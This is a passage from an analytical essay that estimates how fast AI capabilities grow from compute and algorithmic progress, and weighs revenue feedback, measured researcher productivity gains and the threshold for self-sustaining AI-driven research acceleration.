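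MIRI's figure also measures how quickly others can match a capability that a leading model already has. A company that is catching up can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which saves a great deal of compute, but the company with the best model has no better model to copy. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted that the cost of reaching benchmark scores falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thought this overstated algorithmic progress even among companies catching up. Forecasts of how fast the best models improve should therefore not use the 60× rate.

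The lower estimates have problems too. The 2024 study assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill objects that this could badly distort the result, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other figures close to three: a 2025 guess of about four times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about three from a study of open models' prices, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

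One estimate of efficiency gains avoids much of the statistics by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-3, trained in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model trained in 2025, used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models to convert this gap into a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one test, but it makes a severalfold yearly gain hard to doubt.

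### What the two inputs add up to

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. A doubling is then worth 4.5 points, and

ECI points per year = 6.5 × [ln(compute growth) + ln(algorithm growth)],

where ln is the natural logarithm and each growth figure is a yearly multiple.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithm growth per year | Points from compute | Points from algorithms | Total |
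|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 9.8 | 7.1 | 16.9 |
| None | 3 times | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 3.1 times | 3 times | 7.4 | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| None | 10 times | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The historical rates in the first row give about 17 points a year, slightly more than the 14 to 15 that Epoch has measured recently. If compute stopped growing and algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, the pace would fall to about seven points a year. Even that is probably optimistic, because researchers also need growing amounts of compute to test their ideas.

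The last two rows both match the measured pace. If compute has recently grown about threefold a year, freezing it would halve the rate of progress. If compute has hardly grown and algorithms have improved tenfold a year, most of the slowdown people expect from scarce chips would not happen, at least at first. Choosing between these cases requires knowing how much compute was used to train recent closed models, which the companies keep private. Ho observed for Epoch AI in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That supports the last row, though he also attributes much of the improvement to data quality.

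The figure of 6.5 may be too high. It implies that 4.5-fold growth in compute alone should have raised the ECI by almost ten points a year, yet before April 2024 the index rose by only 8.3 points a year from all causes together. It also implies that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, which should double the time horizon. The experiment with model families suggests a weaker effect: in the Llama and Qwen families, doubling the compute lengthened the horizon by only 37%. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so when models of different ages are compared, gains from algorithms can look like gains from compute. If the true slope is lower, compute contributes less than the table shows and something else has to explain the difference.

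### Gains that companies can make only once

Part of the difference could be a change in how companies divide their compute. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 depends on one such change, the rising share used for reinforcement learning. The table shows that share at a company whose training compute grows 4.5-fold each year.

| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth on the year before |
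|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 450 | 10% | 45 | 45 times |
| 2 | 2,025 | 50% | 1,013 | 22.5 times |
| 3 | 9,113 | 50% | 4,556 | 4.5 times |

Once the share settles at 50%, the company keeps the gains it has made but loses the extra growth.

Letting models reason for longer when they answer has a similar limit. If a company lets a model use ten times as much computation on each answer, the answers improve straight away. A second tenfold increase takes a hundred times the original computation, and customers have to wait longer and pay more. Eventually the length of reasoning can grow only as fast as computation gets cheaper or customers become willing to pay more. *METR Time Horizons* credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the view that this kind of scaling was the main driver of recent progress. If he is right, progress should soon return to its pre-2024 pace, according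 to the post.

METR's original paper on the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had made a milder prediction. It predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that companies would partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms.

One-off gains can be large enough to matter for years. A study cited by Epoch AI found that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. At 6.5 points per factor of e, a tenfold gain is worth 15 ECI points, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. The effect on the whole index was smaller, since reasoning models started less than five points above the trend for other models.

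The predicted slowdown had not appeared in the ECI by September 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027. After April 2024 the ECI rose about seven points a year faster than before. Over the two years and five months to GPT-6 Astra, that adds up to roughly 17 extra points, equivalent to about 14 times more effective compute. One-off gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could plausibly account for that much together. If the fast pace continues for another two years, they would have to account for a factor of well over a hundred, and a lasting improvement in the rate of discovery would become the more natural explanation.

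New one-off gains can also replace old ones. If Mythos resulted from a jump in training compute, as Todd thinks plausible, that jump brought later progress forward, and a company can't repeat it every few months.

*METR Time Horizons* draws a more optimistic lesson from the same events. It argues that the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 came "essentially 'for free'", because compute costs were not rising faster than before, so capabilities must depend less on compute than people had thought. This is only half right. Companies did find a much better use for part of their compute, but they could expand that use so quickly because it started as a tiny share of a growing budget.

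### Money, chips, power and local opposition

If the easy reallocations run out, growth will depend more heavily on the total supply of compute. According to Todd, the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so a dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much each year. For compute to grow 4.5-fold a year, spending must rise about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion today, one will cost $10 billion in two years, $100 billion in four and almost $1 trillion in six. According to *METR Time Horizons*, continued scaling after 2030 would cost the industry as a whole trillions of dollars.

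The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3 times a year. If the compute used for a training run grows 4.5 times a year, its share of the world's chips rises by more than a third annually. A share that started at 5% would reach 100% in just under ten years. The practical limit would come much earlier, because companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

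An early sign of scarcity came in 2026, when Todd reported that the price of compute had risen by 30% in four months, the first sharp increase. He wasn't sure whether this was a brief effect of new coding tools or the start of a trend, but he thinks the price could rise much further. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour, and he estimates that one chip can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could do the work of a skilled remote employee, companies might bid the price up towards the $50 an hour that such an employee earns. High prices would attract investment in new factories and data centres, but in the meantime each dollar would buy less compute.

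Chips are useless without memory, buildings and electricity, so a shortage of any one of these can leave the others idle. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument from Epoch that compute growth will slow because lead times, the delays between deciding to build and having working capacity, are getting longer. If a company needs 4.5 times as much compute each year and its next data centre opens six months late, it will have less than half the compute it planned to have on the original opening date.

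Local opposition causes some of these delays. According to figures from The Economist, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, local pushback ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion. Developers can try another town or country, so the industry has not necessarily lost all of that capacity, but the cancellations show that money alone cannot guarantee that a data centre opens on time.

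### How a compute slowdown would affect time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model to estimate how much a compute slowdown would matter. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, that experimental compute is the only input limiting this research, and that improvements may become harder to find. After a while, algorithmic efficiency then grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

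growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute.

Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The return to research, r, is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Slower growth in compute leaves less compute for training and slows the discovery of better algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too, so each doubling of the time horizon takes twice as long.

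To make a forecast, they estimated how much OpenAI had spent on compute for research and training from 2018 to 2025, and converted that spending into amounts of computation. For later years they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information had reported. Under these projections, compute grows at about its earlier rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | If the old trend continues | With OpenAI's projected compute |
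|---|---|---|
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-week horizon at 50% success | | about 2 years later than trend |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | | about 7 years later than trend |

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the time horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every fourteen months afterwards, a milestone two doublings beyond that point arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it arrives three and a half years late.

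The forecast depends on γ staying constant, and the evidence for this is mixed. Across 30 data points from the Llama and Qwen families, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute, but returns seemed to level off somewhat in the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made much less difference. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

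Recent data fit the model less well. With γ at 0.45 and r at the model's value of 0.95, compute growth of 4.5 times a year implies that time horizons grow about 3.8 times a year. This is close to the 3.6 times a year that METR measured for the whole period since 2019. But for models released since the start of 2024, METR measured growth of 17 times a year. Compute would have had to grow about 25-fold a year to produce that, and there is no sign that it did. Either one-off gains raised the time horizon temporarily, and the model may work again once they end, or progress now depends less on compute and the projected delays are too long.

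The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up AI research, since experimental compute is its only research input, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this. Their forecast therefore shows what a compute slowdown would do if AI did not make research faster, but it is not evidence that AI won't make research faster.

### The revenue loop

Compute growth is partly a result of AI progress. A better model earns more revenue, which the company spends on compute to make the next model better. This loop would work even if AI never did any research. Cunningham and colleagues write that it is self-evidently already operating.

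To see when the loop could sustain itself, imagine a company that gets no outside money and spends a fixed share of its revenue on new chips. If 10% more compute brings 10% more revenue, its purchases keep pace with its stock of chips, and compute grows exponentially. If 10% more compute brings 15% more revenue, purchases grow faster than the stock, and growth accelerates. If it brings only 5% more revenue, growth gradually slows.

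In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, leaving out the contribution of extra data, growth accelerates when

(elasticity of revenue to capability) × (elasticity of capability to compute) > 1.

They define capability so that one ECI point is one unit of its logarithm, which makes the second elasticity 6.5. The first elasticity must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must raise revenue by more than about 15%.

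Actual revenue growth gives a rough upper limit on how much each ECI point is worth. Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The table divides the growth in that total by 15 ECI points a year.

| Year | Revenue growth | Revenue growth per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2 times | 8% |
| 2025 | 4.7 times | 10% |
| Early 2026, at a yearly rate | 8 times | 14% |

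Taken at face value, the table's figures show the loop coming close to sustaining itself in early 2026. But revenue would have grown even if capability had not, as more customers discovered existing models and companies hired more sales staff, so the true effect of each ECI point must be smaller than the table shows. The threshold is also higher if the slope of the ECI against compute is below 6.5. At half that slope, each point would have to raise revenue by about 31%.

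The apparent acceleration also comes partly from the mix of companies. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5 times a year while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. The total accelerates even though neither company has sped up, because the faster one makes up a growing share of it. The acceleration stops once the faster company dominates the total. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, which Todd considers unsustainable because there isn't enough compute to serve so many customers.

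Scarce chips also weaken the loop by raising the price of compute. The condition assumes that a company can buy more compute without driving up the price. When many companies spend their new revenue on the same limited supply of chips, part of the money goes to higher prices. If a company's revenue and the price of compute both rise by 30%, it can buy no more compute than before.

The revenue loop matters even if it is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues add its strength to that of the AI research loop, plus a term for revenue spent on experiments and AI researchers. The total could exceed 1 even if each part is below 1. They expect the economic part to work more slowly, since companies need time to sell products and build data centres.

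Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies currently finance their spending more from outside investment than from revenue. If a strong new model convinces investors that future models will be profitable, it can therefore lead to more compute before it has earned anything. This makes the loop faster than sales alone would allow, but also easier to break. Suppose a company earns $10 billion, raises $20 billion from investors and spends all $30 billion. The next year its revenue triples to $30 billion, but investors have lost confidence and contribute nothing, so its budget does not grow.

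Revenue can't grow at these rates indefinitely either. A company that tripled its revenue every year from $100 billion would reach $100 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy, in a little over six years. AI companies can grow for a while by winning a larger share of existing spending. Beyond that, AI has to make the economy grow faster, and there is little sign of this so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

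## Why more productive researchers do not by themselves start a feedback loop

People inside AI companies report much larger gains than those executives did. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Even if they are right, Anthropic's research would not necessarily move four times as fast, because AI may speed up only part of what a project needs. And a constant speed-up would let a company finish research sooner, but the research would keep accelerating only if the speed-up itself kept growing.

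### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 hours instead of 50. Everything else still takes 50 hours, so the project takes 55 hours and goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 hours, so faster coding alone can at most double the pace.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

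overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 2 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Each further speedup of the same part of a project saves less time. In the 100-hour project, a second tenfold improvement in coding saves only 4.5 of the remaining 55 hours. Making everything else 10% faster would save about as much. Once AI codes quickly, how much of the other work it can speed up matters more than further gains in coding.

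At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck as engineers merged more code. Staff working with the newest models also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic because it assumes that the project stays the same. A researcher who once thought for a day about which of ten designs to test might now have AI code all ten and run them. AI-written code then replaces some of the thinking, and the ceiling of 2 no longer holds. How much thinking it can replace depends on the work, and each extra experiment needs more computing power.

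### A permanent lead

Now suppose a company gets past these bottlenecks and doubles its whole research effort, not just its coding. It keeps the effort at twice what it would otherwise have been. Suppose too that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, roughly the historical estimate, and that the return to research is 1, so that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. The doubled effort then ends up doubling efficiency compared with the old path. Normal progress would have delivered the same doubling in

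ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

The company ends up 7.6 months ahead of its old schedule and stays there. Its growth, however, returns to threefold a year.

Growth falls back because the company uses up the easier improvements sooner. As a simple model, suppose the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to research effort divided by the efficiency already reached. In the normal case, research effort and efficiency both triple every year. In the other case, research effort is always twice what it is in the normal case.

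| Year | Efficiency, normal effort | Efficiency, doubled effort | Growth during the year, doubled effort | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | none |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 times | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 3.4 times | 6.9 months |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 3.1 times | 7.4 months |
| 4 | 81 | 161 | 3.0 times | 7.5 months |

Growth jumps from threefold to fivefold in the first year, but most of the extra growth is gone by the second. Someone who looked only at the first year could easily mistake the jump for the start of an explosion.

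A larger increase in research effort produces a longer lead. If effort were permanently ten times higher, the company would end up 25 months ahead but would again grow at its old rate. The lead is shorter if the return to research is lower. With a return of 0.5, doubling the effort gains less than four months.

Efficiency grows faster if the uplift from AI keeps rising. Suppose AI doubles research effort this year, quadruples it next year and multiplies it by eight the year after. Effort then grows sixfold a year instead of threefold and, with a return of 1, efficiency eventually does too. If faster efficiency gains also make the uplift rise faster, growth speeds up again. Whether growth keeps accelerating this way depends on how strong the feedback is.

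A single measurement of uplift therefore can't show that a feedback loop exists, however large the uplift is. That would take comparable measurements over time and a reason to think better models caused the change, and even single measurements have proved hard to get right.

### Randomised trials of single tasks

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the best-known trial, which METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

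That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much, and it was also unusual at the time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. Some of the difference may be because developers who know a large project well have less to gain from help than people who are new to a small task.

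METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table's last column gives the change in working time as uplift, so a task that takes half as long has an uplift of 2.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
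| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero effect. But METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because AI had become so useful that it biased the experiment. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

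Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six of ten equally long tasks and 70% on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 31%, but if developers submit only the first six, the trial finds 5%.

Some participants also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned those tasks to be done without AI, and one participant finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people regardless of how they felt about AI.

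METR points out that these problems seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how wrong the result can be. That gives some confidence in the result for the average open-source developer, but less for staff at AI companies, who are likely to resemble the heavy users who stayed out of the trial. The trial also measured the tools of late 2025, which predate the models behind the largest claims.

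### Why self-reports run high

Because trials are becoming harder to run, much of the recent evidence comes from surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more value they produced, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

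AI can increase researchers' speed more than the value of their output because it changes what they work on. Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week spends 30 hours on her main project, where AI makes her 1.2 times as fast, and 10 hours on dashboards and extra checks, where it makes her ten times as fast. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 hours plus 100 hours, so she can truthfully report that she is 3.4 times as fast. But she would never have spent 100 hours on dashboards and checks. If each of those 100 hours is worth a fifth as much as an hour on the main project, she produces the value of 56 hours instead of 40, or 1.4 times as much.

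In an earlier survey by Anthropic, employees reported a 50% productivity boost, and 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done. Some of this work may be very useful. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. That doesn't mean Anthropic gained four years of research, because no engineer would have spent four years on those errors.

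People also misjudge the comparison. To report an uplift, they have to imagine how their month would have gone without AI, and most can no longer remember working that way. In METR's 2025 trial, participants' estimates of the uplift were about 40 percentage points above the measured result. METR says it knows of no other study that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. There is good reason to adjust self-reports downward, but nobody knows by how much for the tools of 2026.

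The survey gives other grounds for caution. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The answers to two questions about value should have matched but did not. METR's staff, who know its earlier results, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both were exaggerating.

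Anthropic tried to avoid the problem of changing tasks in its fourfold figure by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway. It still expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if Anthropic thinks the answers mostly reflect general impressions, and would not have changed much with different wording, it should say so. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, would prefer an outside party to run such surveys, and would give most weight to employees who understand exactly what the different kinds of uplift mean.

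METR had raised similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing was a problem. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

By October 2026 the reported gains had grown again. Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. The number comes from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. METR estimated that AI had sped up the company as a whole about twofold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote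 that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a post quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What eight times as much code implies

Merged code can be counted without relying on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. The company also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

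Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold figure would imply if the new lines were as good as the old ones. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that people divide their time sensibly. In his simplest model,

uplift = M^β,

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that used to go on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

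This is higher than the ceiling of 2 under Amdahl's law because, in the model, code can substitute for other work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can do so. At zero, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. At higher values, extra code can make up for doing less of the other work. Kwa tried a wide range of elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
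|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free most of their coding time for other things. If it substitutes well, they would spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would be enough. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to 7.4, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence.

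The result depends much more on β, which Kwa chose by asking people what seemed reasonable. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%.

The eightfold figure is impossible if the elasticity is zero, meaning that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Free coding would then let people do twice as much of the other work, for which they would need only twice as much code. So either code can replace a fair amount of other work, or most of the new lines are less valuable than the old ones.

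METR's 2025 trial provides evidence for the second explanation. The ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, real output grew 4.4-fold. AI may also help more with unimportant code than with important code. When Kwa allows for both, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

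People also write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Code that passes its tests isn't always usable either. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

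Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents. His colleague Nate Rush thinks he relies too heavily on one number, the growth in lines of code. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real growth in code is closer to 2.5 times, which would make the uplift about 1.6 in Kwa's simplest model. Rush seems closer to the truth about how much we can infer from the line count. But Kwa leaves out AI's help with other work, which would push the estimate up. If AI made everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, his figure of 2.8 would become 3.2.

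More productive people still have to share the same computers. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which

research speed-up = (uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

An uplift of 2.8 with no extra compute makes research 1.8 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a lasting doubling, even though its staff reported much larger gains. If research effort stayed at 1.8 times its earlier level and the uplift stopped rising, the company would end up about six months ahead, under the same assumptions that gave 7.6 months for a doubling.

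### From pull requests to releases

A pull request, a set of changes a developer proposes to a codebase, is closer to a finished piece of work than a line of code is. One study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so the results are better read as an upper bound than as typical.

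The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 109% increase. The company also changed in other ways, so AI may not have caused all of it. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

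People seem not to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and longer working time explained at most a fifth of the gain. AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The increase in older repositories was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, which fits METR's early finding that AI did little for people working on mature projects.

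The bottleneck moved to review, as it had at Anthropic. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company mostly solved this by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented less on the pull requests they did review. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether code that works today will be hard to maintain next year.

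He and colleagues did not measure what the additional code was worth. Demirer, Musolff and Yang came closer to doing so by measuring releases, the versions of software that reach users. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, the coding activity behind each release more than doubled. Some releases may contain more than they used to, in which case 30% understates the benefit. The extra activity may also consist of wordy code, abandoned attempts and changes awaiting review.

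### Whether uplift is rising because models improve

Most of the measures that cover more than one date have risen, and a feedback loop would need them to.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, median gain in value | 1.3 times (March 2025, from memory) | 2 times (March 2026) |
| Anthropic staff, self-reported output | 4 times (March 2026) | 12 times (October 2026) |
| Lines merged per person at Anthropic, compared with 2021–2024 | 2.5 times (end of 2025) | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) |
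| Pull requests per developer in He and colleagues' study | 1.5 times (three months after adopting AI) | 2 times (nine months after) |

The self-reports are the weakest of these, since Anthropic polled different people in different ways. METR used the same question for each date, but it asked people in 2026 to remember 2025. Its respondents also expected to reach 2.5 times by March 2027, which would be a rise of 25% in a year, compared with more than 50% the year before.

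Uplift can also rise without better models, as developers learn what to hand over to AI, managers buy more subscriptions, and teams reorganise their work. These gains may take two years to arrive, but they end once everyone has made the change, so they would produce a lead but not a feedback loop. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of three new Claude models, but could not. When they added an imaginary model release in August 2025, a month without a real one, they estimated as large an effect as for the real releases.

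The timing gives some support to the idea that models matter. Lines of code per person at Anthropic were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster once models could work alone for longer. According to Kwa, AI was already writing most of the company's code by the end of 2025, so the later jump from 2.5 to 8 times can't have come mainly from people trying AI for the first time. It could still reflect people learning to run several agents at once.

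A cleaner test would give some researchers each new model while others kept an old one. Both groups would gain experience, but only the first would get more capable models. Companies have little reason to run this test because it would slow down some of their own staff. Repeating the same survey with the same people, as METR plans to do, is easier and would at least remove the problem of memory.

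Steady improvement in AI coding would not be enough to start a feedback loop if other work remained a strict bottleneck. In a project that is half coding, raising the coding speed-up from 3 to 9 lifts the overall uplift from 1.5 to 1.8, and raising the speed-up to 27 lifts the uplift only to 1.93. The gains shrink even though the models keep improving, so the result is a temporary growth spurt. To keep uplift rising, AI has to take on a growing share of the rest of research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting their results. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers drew a similar distinction when Anthropic published its code figures, seeing a large gap between agents that write code for human engineers and agents that manage the whole effort.

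## How strong the feedback must be to sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how much AI has to add to research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They start from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which people do all the research, and add AI as a researcher.

### From Jones's model to a threshold

In Jones's model, the progress researchers make each year depends on how much effort they put in and how advanced the technology already is. Applied to AI,

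yearly gain in A = constant × R^λ × A^φ,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more effort raises the yearly gain by λ%. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^(1 − φ).

If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, unless research effort rises too. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors estimate that φ is well below 1, and Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software find the same. A research staff of constant size therefore improves efficiency by a smaller percentage each year.

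The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^(1 − φ). In the long run, 1% more effort then raises efficiency by λ/(1 − φ)%, and this ratio is the return to research.

Once AI does some of the research, better algorithms also raise research effort. Suppose researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient, which makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.6% to research effort. Effort then rises by 1.2%. If the return to research is 1, the extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 1.2%. That is more than the 1% that started the process, so the acceleration sustains itself. If each 1% of capability added only 0.4% to effort, the second gain would be 0.8%, the third 0.64%, and the process would die down. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore

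(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

The left side is the loop gain. The total elasticity, E, is the percentage change in the yearly gain when efficiency rises by 1% and outside inputs stay fixed. It equals the loop gain when λ is 1 and φ is 0. Otherwise the two can differ, but they still cross 1 at the same point. A tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^(E − 1).

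| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | After a hundredfold gain | Doubling time after a tenfold gain, if 12 months at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 times | 0.40 times | 19 months |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times | 2.51 times | 7.6 months |

With a total elasticity of 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into just under eight years. Any constant value above 1 implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is one reason to doubt that the value would stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels use 50% of a chip's capacity, better ones can at most double their efficiency. AI that was good only at writing kernels could push the loop gain above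 1 for a while, but the faster growth would not last.

In this condition, "capability" means the ability to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broader capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy accelerating similarly.

### What current data imply

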